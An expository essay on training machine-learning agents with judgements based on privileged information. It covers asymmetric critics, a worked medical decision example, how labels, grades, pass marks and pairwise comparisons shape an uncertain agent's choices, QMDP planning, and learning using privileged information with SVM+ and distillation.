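# Training on judgements made with information the agent did not have

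## Judges who know more than the agent did

Developers of machine-learning systems often train an agent (a program that chooses actions) with judgements based on facts the agent did not have when it acted, such as the exact state of a simulated world, the solution to a problem, or what happened afterwards. Researchers call such facts *privileged information*. The practice often works well, but the agent has to act under uncertainty that its judge did not face. Depending on how the extra information enters training, the agent may learn to hedge, to gather information, to abstain, or to gamble as if it knew the facts.

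*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm that Sony AI built to play people under competition rules. The team trained its rally play entirely in simulation, one shot at a time. The simulator tracked the ball's exact position, velocity and spin, but the program that moved the arm received only a short history of simulated sensor readings, to which the team had added random errors, delays and gaps to resemble the output of real cameras. A second program received the exact values and estimated how well each shot was likely to go, and these estimates guided the first program's training. The reward also used information that was unavailable when the arm moved, because the team computed it after the shot, from whether the robot had missed the ball, hit it without returning it, or returned it.

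In a real match, the ball's true state is unavailable. Ace's cameras locate the ball with an average error of 3 millimetres and a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and the better-informed program is not used. In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. It has since beaten seven ranked professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). It is hard to tell from these results how much the extra information helped, because the team also built its own arm and a new camera system. Peter Dürr, the project's lead engineer, says in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that he "didn't believe in the privileged-critic approach at the beginning" and that internal experiments changed his mind. The gap between what the judge and the agent know is fairly small in Ace's case, because its readings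 are only slightly wrong and are updated many times a second. The gap would be larger if the agent were a doctor who could not tell which of two diseases a patient had.

### Why developers train this way

Often the extra information is already available, because a simulator must track the full state of its world to run. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists what this state typically includes: exact velocities of a robot's parts, contact forces, object positions, terrain shape, and the parameters that generated the scene. A physical robot can measure few of these directly.

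The judge's information may also take less computation to obtain than the agent's. *Echo* (2026), which presents a method for training controllers that act from camera images, points out that reading the state from a simulator takes little computation, while rendering the camera images can take a lot.

Outside simulation, later events may be the only evidence available. A hospital's records show whether a treatment worked, but rarely what the best guess would have been when the doctor chose it. Better-informed labels also tend to be more accurate. A pathologist with a tissue sample can correct a diagnosis that someone else made from a scan, and a marker who has the answer to an equation can check many attempts without following the working. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2024) give the general advice "Don't make the problem harder than it is" in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric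 Actor-Critic Methods*.

### Basic terms

The *state*, s, is the full condition of the environment, part of which may be hidden from the agent. An *observation*, o, is what the agent receives at one moment, and an *action*, a, is what it does in response. The *history*, h, is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For Ace, the state includes the ball's true spin, and an observation includes one noisy reading of that spin. Ace uses a run of recent readings in place of the full history.

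A history usually leaves several states possible. The *belief*, b(s | h), is the probability of each state given the history. An ideal reasoner could compute it from the evidence, but a trained neural network need not store it in recognisable form. The *policy*, π(a | h), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. A policy that the agent can use takes h as its input and has no access to s.

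A *reward*, r, is a number that scores one step. The *value* of a history, V(h), is the total future reward the agent will collect on average if it continues from h with its present policy. Q(h, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a. A *critic* is a learned estimate of such values, and the policy that learns from it is called the *actor*. Developers use the critic only during training, so it can take the state as input, as Ace's did.

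A *reward model* also produces scores, but its scores serve as the agent's reward, whereas a critic predicts reward that comes from another process. Developers train a reward model on evaluators' judgements, such as ratings or choices between two answers, and then use it to score the agent's outputs in the evaluators' place. Errors in the reward model therefore change what the agent is trained to achieve.

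Two ways of turning such signals into behaviour recur. In *imitation*, developers train the policy to give high probability to the actions of an expert. A *policy gradient* method has the agent try actions and then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) Q(hₜ, aₜ) ],

where J is the average total reward, t counts the steps, E denotes an average over the agent's experience and γ is a discount on later rewards. In words: each action pushes its own probability up in proportion to the reward that follows it, and actions with the higher values win out over the rest.

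A *verdict* is any signal that judges an action, whether a label, score, comparison or pass/fail mark. The *expected verdict* on an action is the average verdict over everything the agent cannot rule out, weighted by probability. If the verdict v(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, the expected verdict after history h is Σₛ b(s | h) v(s, a). An agent that sees only h cannot adjust its behaviour to the particular s that each verdict depends on.

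### The formal model

The standard model of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, an initial state s₀ is drawn from a distribution P. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ with probability O(oₜ | sₜ), chooses an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) is the history so far, and earns a reward rₜ whose distribution R depends on sₜ and aₜ. The next state has probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The process is called "Markov" because the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy π that maximises the average of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. For tasks of fixed length, one can drop the discount γ and sum the rewards.

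Privileged information changes how an agent is trained, but the goal is still to find the best policy that depends only on observations and actions. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these policies from a wider class that can also depend on states. Developers may run policies from the wider class during training, but only those that don't depend on states will work at deployment. The best policy in the wider class may score higher, and further training cannot remove that difference.

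### What the judge may know, and how it reaches the agent

Privileged information can concern the *hidden present state*, a fact that was already true when the agent acted but that the agent could not see, such as the spin of a ball or the disease behind a symptom. The agent could have seen it with a better instrument. The judge does not need to know the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) counts extra camera views and knowledge stored in large pretrained models as usable signals, and Lambrechts and colleagues add other agents' observations.

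Privileged information can concern a future outcome, in which case it is called *hindsight*. The outcome may depend partly on chance events that had not yet happened when the agent acted, so no instrument could have measured it in time. In practice, information about an outcome can also be information about the hidden state. A patient's recovery, for example, is an outcome, but it is also evidence about which disease the patient had all along. What a fact is about is separate from when the judge learns it, so Cai and colleagues distinguish training that uses the hidden state during an episode from training that reveals it only at the end.

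The judge's extra information can also be the correct answer to a question. This case is unusual because the agent may already have all the evidence it needs, as in an arithmetic problem, where the answer follows from the problem itself. The agent's uncertainty then comes from the limits of its own reasoning, and the probabilities in its belief describe how often it would be right in cases that look alike to it. One can still model this case as a POMDP by treating the answer as a hidden part of the state, but here the agent can learn more about that state by thinking longer, whereas in other cases it would need more observations.

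All of this information can enter training through a *teacher*, a better-informed expert or model that supplies targets for the *student* to match. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) gave a planning program privileged state information and used the planner to guide a learner that saw only a reduced view of the same world. They then ran the learner on a real four-legged robot among obstacles. The information can also enter through value estimates, as with Ace, where the critic received the true state and the actor did not. Cai and colleagues treat these as the two main approaches in research that trains on simulators.

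The remaining way for information the agent did not have to enter training is through evaluators' judgements. The evaluator may be a person who rates an answer after reading the solution, a reward model trained on such ratings, or a program that compares an answer with a key. The consequences of an error depend on how the information enters. When a critic has the extra information, a separate reward still defines success and the critic only helps the agent achieve it, whereas a teacher's actions or an evaluator's marks may themselves define success.

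Whichever route developers take, they have to keep the extra information out of the agent's inputs. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns against accidentally feeding a student a contact label or a terrain map that the real robot will lack. Such a leak is an engineering mistake that testing under deployment conditions should expose, and the harder problems arise when the extra information is successfully kept out.

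### A doctor, two conditions and three drugs

A small medical example lets us work through those problems with numbers. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from a case the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991. A patient has either condition 1, with probability 0.6, or condition 2, with probability 0.4, and the doctor cannot tell which. Drug A is worth +100 in condition 1 and −100 in condition 2. Drug B is the reverse. Drug C is worth +80 in both. Before prescribing, the doctor may run a test, which reveals the condition and subtracts 5 from the total, or wait a day, which reveals nothing and subtracts 1. The case ends when the doctor gives a drug.

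| Course of action | Condition 1 (0.6) | Condition 2 (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 | −100 | +20 |
| Drug B | −100 | +100 | −20 |
| Drug C | +80 | +80 | +80 |
| Test, then the matching drug | +95 | +95 | +95 |
| Wait a day, then drug C | +79 | +79 | +79 |

The condition is the state, the test result is an observation, and the doctor's initial belief is 0.6 for condition 1 and 0.4 for condition 2. Waiting adds to the history without changing her belief, while testing makes her certain of the condition. A doctor who could see the condition without testing would average 100. The actual doctor does best by testing, which averages 95; without a test, she can average at most 80. Testing is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers her reward by less than 20. If p is her probability for condition 1, drug A averages 200p − 100, so it beats drug C only when p exceeds 0.9.

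Each kind of privileged information has a counterpart here. The hidden state is the condition. The outcome is how the patient fares, which reveals the condition after drug A or B but not after drug C, because C works equally well for both conditions. The correct answer is the name of the drug that suits the condition, which can be A or B but never C.

That last fact is central to Jackson's case. If no test is available, the doctor should give drug C, even though she is certain that one of the other two would do more good, because she cannot tell which. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) uses the case to defend a version of consequentialism (the view that the results of acts make them right or wrong) that ranks acts by their expected results, given what the agent has reason to believe. Choosing the drug most likely to be best would be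 a poor substitute, because in the numbers above that drug is A, which averages 60 points less than C.

Philosophers dispute what the case proves. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, credits its structure to earlier work by Donald Regan and examines Michael Zimmerman's version, in which the two risky drugs are equally likely to cure or to kill. Zimmerman argues that a conscientious doctor would give the safe drug, and that a conscientious doctor never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. He concludes that giving the safe drug cannot be wrong, so a theory that requires her to do what is actually best must be false.

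Smith replies that the same reasoning would also refute Zimmerman's own view that an agent ought to maximise expected value. In her counterexample, a doctor can give either of two treatments or leave the patient untreated, and he has no probabilities for the outcomes. A reliable colleague tells him that leaving the patient untreated does not maximise expected value. But the patient might lose a hand under either treatment, and leaving her untreated risks far less. It seems wise for him not to treat her, though he knows that this is wrong by the standard of expected value. Fred Feldman, who takes his own doctor example from Jackson, similarly argues that utilitarians who worry that nobody can work out which act has the best results should not expect switching to expected utility to solve their problem.

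Neither objection supports gambling on drug A. Smith accepts that the doctor in the original case ought, in some sense, to give the safe drug, but she disputes that this is the only sense of "ought" that matters. The objections apply to real clinics, where the probabilities are often unknown. But in the constructed problem the probabilities and payoffs are given, so drug C is the right choice for a doctor who cannot test, even though a colleague who could see the condition would never prescribe it.

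## What different kinds of verdict teach an uncertain agent

Suppose a developer trains a program to do the doctor's job with the same drugs and odds. The program's choices are judged by a colleague who can see the condition, which the program cannot, and who is never wrong about the facts. The program may still learn to give the safe drug C, run the test, gamble on drug A, or put off the decision forever. Which of these it learns depends in large part on the form of the verdict. The colleague might name the best drug, grade the one the program gave, pass or fail it, or say which of two drugs was better.

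### How hidden facts average out

All untested patients give the program the same history, h, so training can only fit its response to the verdicts on the whole group.

Take a program that learns to predict the verdict v(s, a) on each action, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. If it predicts the number f for action a, its average penalty after history h is

E[(f − v)² | h] = f² − 2f E[v | h] + E[v² | h].

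The slope of this expression with respect to f is 2f − 2E[v | h], which is zero when f = E[v | h], so the best prediction is the expected verdict, Σₛ b(s | h) v(s, a). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any *hidden context*, their term for information that affects a judgement but is missing from the learner's inputs. Facts that only the evaluator can see are one of their examples. If the colleague grades drug A by its value to the patient, the program's prediction settles at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, a value that no patient gets. The average squared error is still 9,600, and more data will not reduce it, because it comes from differences between patients that the program cannot see.

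To train a program to copy actions, developers usually use a *cross-entropy* penalty, −log π(a* | h), where a* is the action that the colleague names. If the colleague names action a in a fraction q(a | h) of cases, the average penalty is −Σₐ q(a | h) log π(a | h). This is lowest when π(a | h) = q(a | h), so the program learns to choose each action as often as the colleague named it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this "policy averaging". Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, derive the same result for a language model that learns from a copy of itself with extra context. They also show that the mismatch left after the best possible fit equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden context, which measures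 how much the teacher's choices depend on what the student cannot see. In the drug example it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two drugs.

Reinforcement learning also averages the verdicts. When the verdict is the reward, each policy-gradient update is the verdict multiplied by ∇ log π(a | h), where a is the action and h is the history. This gradient depends only on a and h, but the verdict also depends on the hidden state. Drug A earns +100 for one patient and −100 for another with the same history, so its probability goes up after the first and down after the second. Over many patients, the net effect is the same as if every verdict on A had been 20, the expected verdict. Unlike a program trained by copying, this one moves towards whichever action has the highest expected verdict and drops the others.

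These results assume plenty of data, a learner flexible enough to fit it, and training cases in the right proportions. Weihs and colleagues average over the states in the training data, so a program trained on a ward where half the patients had condition 2 would learn an average for that ward.

### Naming the best drug

The colleague names drug A for 60% of patients, drug B for 40% and drug C for none. A program that copies these frequencies earns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−20) = 4 on average. If it always gives the most frequently named drug, A, it earns 20. Drug C would have earned 80, but it never appears in the labels. The test never appears either, because the colleague can already see the condition and doesn't need it.

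Weihs and colleagues describe a game with the same structure, called Poisoned Doors. One door is worth 1 point but opens only with a code, which the player has to work out by trial and error. Of the other doors, one is worth 2 points and the rest lose the player 2 points each, and the position of the good door changes each time. An expert who knows its position always chooses it. With four doors in all, a student that copies the expert chooses at random among the three doors without a code and loses two thirds of a point on average.

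The colleague could instead give one mark whenever the program's drug matches the informed choice. The expected marks are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so a program that maximises them always gives A, as it would whenever condition 1 was more likely than condition 2. But A is the better drug only when the probability of condition 1 is above 0.9, so training on these marks teaches the program to gamble on A when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.9.

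If the program can test before it prescribes, what it learns depends on what the colleague marks. A colleague who marks every step against what an informed doctor would do gives no credit for the test. One who marks only the final drug gives full marks to a program that tests and then prescribes correctly, so the program learns to test, which happens to be the best choice here. But this mark ignores the 5 that the test subtracts. If the test subtracted 50 instead, the program would still test, even though testing would be worth 50 and drug C would be worth 80.

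### Grades and pass marks

Now suppose the colleague grades each drug by its value to the patient. The expected grades are 20 for A, −20 for B and 80 for C, so the program learns to give C. The colleague knows that C was not the best drug for any patient, but the grades also show that it was always close to the best.

The colleague may prefer to grade by *regret*, the shortfall from the best result that was possible for that patient. For a patient with condition 1, A has a regret of 0, C of 20 and B of 200. Written as negative grades, the averages are −80 for A, −120 for B and −20 for C, so C again has the highest average. In general, grading by regret ranks the actions in the same order as grading by result, because the best possible result depends on the patient and not on the program's action, so subtracting it lowers every action's expected grade by the same amount.

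Using a different scale for different patients is riskier. If the colleague doubled every grade for patients with condition 2, those patients would count twice in the average, and the program would act as if the probability of condition 2 were 0.57. It would still choose drug C here, but in a closer case it could choose a different drug.

A pass mark discards most of the information in a grade, and its effect depends on where the colleague sets the threshold. If any improvement counts as a pass, C always passes and A passes 60% of the time. If the total must exceed 90, C never passes and A becomes the best drug. The table gives each drug's expected verdict when no test is available, including the results for comparisons, which are explained below.

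| Form of the informed verdict | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Drug favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark for the informed choice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Share of comparisons won | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Pass if the total exceeds 90 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Pass if the patient improves | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | C |
| Value to the patient | 20 | −20 | 80 | C |
| Value minus the best possible | −80 | −120 | −20 | C |

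The right threshold also depends on the options. Once the program can test, it has no reason to do so if a pass requires only improvement, because drug C and testing both always pass, even though testing is worth 15 more. Raising the threshold to 90 fixes this, because testing yields 95 and C yields 80. If the colleague raised it to 97, testing would always fail and only A and B could pass without a test, so the program would go back to gambling on A. Language model developers often grade pass/fail, and a later section covers what this teaches about guessing and abstaining.

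### Grades that assume the agent will soon know

Grading a drug is easy because the case ends when the patient takes it. After a test or a day's wait, the program still has to choose a drug, so the colleague must estimate how well things will go from there. The obvious estimate is what the colleague could achieve by taking over. A colleague who knows the condition will always get 100 from the next drug, so the grade for testing is −5 + 100 = 95 and the grade for waiting is −1 + 100 = 99.

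The program therefore waits. The next day it has no new information and the grades are the same, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever, losing 1 a day. Testing at once is worth 95, while waiting is worth at most 94 because the program will still need the test afterwards. The grade for waiting is 5 too high because it omits the 5 deducted for a test, which the program needs and the colleague does not.

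Researchers know this way of scoring actions as QMDP, after the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a POMDP in which the agent can see the state. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as a cheap way to plan when exact solutions are out of reach. The planner first computes Q*(s, a), the value of each action for an agent that always sees the state, and then chooses the action with the highest average under its belief b:

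Q_MDP(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q*(s, a).

The correct value, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) sets it out, is

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′),

where b′ is the agent's belief after it takes action a and observes o, and V(b′) is the best it can do from that belief. Both formulas give the same immediate reward. They differ over the future, because QMDP lets the agent choose its next action separately for each state, while a real agent has to make one choice for all the states it cannot tell apart. QMDP can therefore overrate an action but never underrate it. In the drug example, QMDP gives the right value for each drug, since nothing follows, and for the test, since afterwards the program really does know the condition. Its only error is on waiting, which leaves the program uncertain.

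Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that an uncertain robot may do better to act to gather information. QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, and Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) conclude in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* that it and similar methods will never take an action whose only benefit is information. They illustrate this with the tiger problem, a standard test case in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. In their version, the reward is 100 for opening the door without the tiger and 0 for opening the tiger's door. Listening reduces the reward by 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They say that QMDP would open a door at random.

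This is inconsistent with their own numbers. The formula gives −1 + 100 = 99 for listening and 50 for either door, so QMDP would listen, but only because listening carries the smallest penalty of any way to delay the choice. If the agent could also wait without a penalty, waiting would score 100 and QMDP would never listen. Arora and colleagues are right about a learner that copies the informed agent's actions, because an agent that knows the tiger's location never listens.

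Their other example supports their case better. A drone has to find a car in one of nine squares. It can climb to see all of them at a cost of 2, or move to a neighbouring square at a cost of 1. QMDP chooses to move because it assumes the car's location will be known after the next action anyway.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* reports that several simple methods came close to the best possible policy on very small problems, but that none could solve a somewhat larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation.

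The colleague can fix this by grading each action according to what the program itself will do afterwards. If the program would test after waiting, waiting gets 94, and if it would give drug C, waiting gets 79. In both cases, testing gets 95 if the program knows how to use the result. An untrained program might ignore the result and give C anyway, and testing would then get only 75, less than giving C at once. The grade for testing can rise to 95 only after the program has tried the test often enough to learn how to use the results.

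### Comparisons and the Borda count

Developers commonly train reward models for language models on comparisons between two answers. The usual method uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each answer a score û and assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded comparisons.

If the colleague can see the condition and always prefers the drug that works better for that patient, A beats C for the 60% of patients who have condition 1. A and C each beat B 60% of the time. On average against the other two drugs, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B, so a program that maximises them gives drug A.

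Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this way of fitting scores always ranks options by their average rate of wins, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The proof rests on a property of the best fit. If every pair of options comes up equally often, the total number of wins that the scores predict for each option equals the number it actually had. Let

G(x) = Σ_c σ(x − û(c))

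be the predicted wins of an option with score x against all the options c, counting half a win against itself. G increases with x, so an option has a higher score than another exactly when it has won more often.

The Borda count does not reflect how much better the winner of each comparison was. In each condition, A is either the best drug or the worst and C is in the middle, and only these rankings affect the result. Changing A's value in condition 2 from −100 to −10,000 would not change any comparison. Neither would changing it to +70, even though A would then average 88 and be the right drug to give. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the order of the options' expected utilities.

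In this example the privileged information does harm. A colleague who knew the probabilities and payoffs but could not see the condition would always choose C over A and over B, and the fitted scores would rank C first.

A program can also make the opposite error and learn to avoid a gamble worth taking. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option a is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, option b is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and option c is always worth 2. Option a has by far the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and it wins 60% of its comparisons with each of them. But b beats c so often that b has the highest Borda count.

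In voting theory, a *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats each of its rivals head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that treats language model training as a kind of voting, notes that the Borda count can fail to choose the Condorcet winner. A rule that always chose it would correct the three-option example but would not help the doctor, because drug A beats both other drugs head to head.

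Scores also depend on which options the evaluator compares. Suppose the colleague compares only drug A, drug B, and testing before giving the matching drug. A wins 60% of its comparisons and testing wins 50%, so A ranks first. If the colleague adds drug C, which loses to testing every time, testing's win rate rises to 67% while A's stays at 60%. The program now learns to test, although nothing about A or the test has changed. For a language model, the comparisons depend on which answers the developer happened to sample.

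Comparisons do rank options correctly in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking agrees with expected utility if hidden context adds independent random variation from the same distribution to every option, and small differences in that variation are possible. Ordinary noise in evaluators' judgements may be roughly like this. The drug example does not fit, because the condition changes the value of A by 200 but does not affect the value of C.

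The same researchers tested the theory on a simulated problem in which some options were worth either double their average or nothing, depending on a hidden variable. The scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the true averages. They then trained reward models on real comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some evaluators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

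The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end of that range. The more successful version cut the rate to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The hidden context in this experiment was the instruction the evaluators had received, so the experiment did not measure how large the effect would be when evaluators know facts that the model lacks. The remedy also learns from comparisons alone, so it cannot always recover expected utility.

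### When informed verdicts teach sound choices

Informed verdicts lead to the right choice if their average for each action ranks the actions by their real value to the agent. One way to guarantee this is to make the verdicts proportional to utility, on the same scale in every state:

v(s, a) = k u(s, a) + c(s), with k > 0.

Here u is the utility of the action in that state, and c can be any quantity that does not depend on the action, such as the best possible result. A pass mark meets this condition if only two outcomes matter and the mark separates them. Verdicts that don't meet it may still favour the right action, as the pass mark for improvement did with the three drugs, but whether they do depends on the numbers.

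When further decisions follow, u must include what the agent itself will achieve with the information it will have. The judge may use the true state to estimate this, as long as it does not assume the agent will also know the state. A later section gives the proof for critics.

The average must also cover all the cases that look alike to the agent, in the proportions it will meet them. If a developer keeps only the records of patients who improved, drug A appears to be worth 100 and drug C 80, because the data leave out the patients A harmed. The same thing can happen without deliberate filtering. Suppose the records come from a hospital whose doctors could see the condition and gave A only to patients with condition 1 and B only to patients with condition 2. Both drugs would have a perfect record, and a program that learned from these results would expect 100 from either. The developer can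 avoid this in a simulator by trying every drug on every patient, and elsewhere by choosing drugs without using the hidden condition.

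## Learning using privileged information in classification

A program that only diagnoses patients has a simpler job than one that treats them, because it does not have to weigh the consequences of a choice. Developers can train it on old medical records, which often contain facts that emerged too late to help with the diagnosis. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) sets out a general framework for using such facts, called *learning using privileged information* (LUPI).

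In ordinary classification, a program learns from pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct label. In learning using privileged information (LUPI), it learns from triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information that exists only for the training examples. The finished program predicts y from x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, stress that the goal is exactly the same as in ordinary classification, to find the rule that makes the fewest errors given x.

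*SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a summary of the 2009 work, gives several examples. To classify proteins, x is a protein's sequence of amino acids, y is its place in a hierarchy of evolutionary relationships, and x* is its three-dimensional structure. Experts build the hierarchy from the structures, but determining a structure is slow and difficult, so a program that needs only the sequence would be useful. In prognosis, x is a patient's current symptoms, y is the outcome of treatment after a year, and x* is how the symptoms developed at three, six and nine months. For telling handwritten 5s from 8s, x* came from an expert's impressions. The expert wrote a poetic description of each digit, and the researchers converted it into 21 numerical features such as stability and aggressiveness.

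### How SVM+ learns which examples are hard

Vashist and Vapnik's method, SVM+, extends the *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the classes are y = +1 and y = −1, the SVM computes w·x + d, where w is a list of weights and d is a constant, and predicts the class from the sign. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Real classes usually overlap, so each training example i has a *slack* ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short of the margin. Training has to

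minimise ½‖w‖² + κ Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + d) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

A smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin, and κ sets the weight of the slack penalty relative to margin width. Slack measures how hard an example is for the classifier. An example far enough on the correct side of the boundary needs no slack, and one on the wrong side needs more than 1.

With n examples, training has to find n slacks as well as the boundary. SVM+ replaces the separate slacks with a single *correcting function* of the privileged information, w*·xᵢ* + d*. In the version that Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, present, the problem becomes

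minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + κ Σᵢ (w*·xᵢ* + d*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + d) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + d*) and w*·xᵢ* + d* ≥ 0 for every i.

Here γ limits how complicated the correcting function can be. Training finds both functions together, and the developer then discards the correcting function.

Suppose a protein's sequence resembles those of one family but the protein belongs to another. An ordinary SVM can give that protein a large slack regardless of the slack it gives other proteins. SVM+ gives similar slack to proteins with similar structures. If proteins with that kind of structure are generally hard to classify from their sequences, they all get a large slack and have little effect on the boundary. Otherwise the slack stays small and the boundary has to move to fit the protein.

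*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) presents a later method, Margin Transfer, that makes the idea more explicit. Margin Transfer first trains an SVM on x* and measures how clearly it classifies each example. It then trains a second SVM on x, and requires a wide margin only for examples that the first classified clearly. The method assumes that examples that are easy to classify from x* are also easy to classify from x. This can fail when x* is very informative. If x* were a test that settled every diagnosis, every example would look equally easy, and the second SVM would learn nothing about which patients are hard to diagnose from their symptoms.

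### The promised gain in speed

LUPI's main attraction is that it may need fewer examples. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, theory guarantees that the classifier's *excess error*, the difference between its error rate and that of the best boundary, shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If the classes overlap, the general guarantee is only 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that 320 examples at the faster rate give about the same bound as 100,000 at the slower one.

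They suggest that the slower rate comes from having to estimate all the slacks. If a teacher who already knew the best boundary told the learner how much slack each example needs, training would only have to find w and d. The excess error would then shrink at about 1/n, even though the classes overlap. The examples would constrain the boundary more tightly because the learner would know how far the best boundary misses each one.

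No real teacher knows these slacks, so the learner has to estimate them from x*, which is all the teacher can supply. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that the error in this estimate normally shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, which would cancel the gain. A well-chosen x* could allow faster learning, but they say they are only guessing that a good teacher can find one.

Pechyony and Vapnik give more precise conditions. The most demanding is that some available correcting function must reproduce the best classifier's loss on every possible example. Learning from x and x* together must also be fast. The classifier that uses only x is then learned at the fast rate too. If no correcting function meets the first condition, the bound still converges quickly, but to a level that depends on the best correcting function available.

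They also construct a problem in which the gain is certain. In it, x has four possible values and two rules are nearly tied, with one wrong slightly less than a quarter of the time and the other slightly more. Ordinary training needs many examples to tell which rule is better, and its excess error shrinks at a rate of only 1/√n. With a suitable x*, the rate is 1/n. Both methods converge to the same rule, which is still wrong almost a quarter of the time.

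Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in this theory. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how much data is needed to choose among the rules. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the dimensions for the classifier and the correcting function. Sharoni and Sabato construct two classes of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d instead of 2d. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, the combined dimension is at most about 14 times the sum plus one, so the amount of data needed still depends on the sum, but with a larger constant.

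Their second result, which matters more in practice, is that the worst-case guarantee can beat that of ordinary training only if the class of rules on x* is about as simple as the class of rules on x, or simpler. A pathologist's report on a biopsy may qualify. Vapnik and Izmailov note that its specialised vocabulary describes only the growth of cancer, while pixels can describe any picture. A high-resolution copy of a blurred image probably would not qualify, though it looks like an obvious choice.

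### Learning from the teacher's predictions

Later methods try to transfer what the teacher has learned about the labels. Vapnik and Izmailov's *knowledge transfer* starts by training a classifier on x* alone. It then approximates this classifier as a weighted sum of a few functions of x*, each measuring similarity to a reference case. With biopsies, one function might measure how closely a report resembles a description of aggressive cell growth. For each function, the method trains a regression that predicts its value from the image x. It then puts the predicted values into the weighted sum, and refits the weights if the predictions are too inaccurate.

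These regressions can learn only an average over the values of x* that could accompany a given x. Vapnik and Izmailov say in a footnote that a rule based on x* cannot beat the best rule based on x, because all the information originates in x. This is reasonable when a pathologist describes the same image that the program sees. It does not hold for their example of predicting the outcome of surgery, where x* includes complications that occurred after the prediction. Those complications contain new information about the outcome that a program cannot recover from x alone.

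Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues introduced *generalised distillation* in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (2016). In the form that Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) give in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, a teacher gₜ first learns to predict y from x and x* together. Its predictions then become *soft labels*, which are probabilities for each class instead of a single answer. A student g, which sees only x, learns by minimising

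(1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(g(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(g(xᵢ)))], with sᵢ = σ(gₜ(xᵢ, xᵢ*)/T).

Here ℓ is a penalty such as cross-entropy, and σ converts scores into probabilities. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student copies the teacher instead of fitting the true labels. A temperature T above 1 makes the soft labels less extreme.

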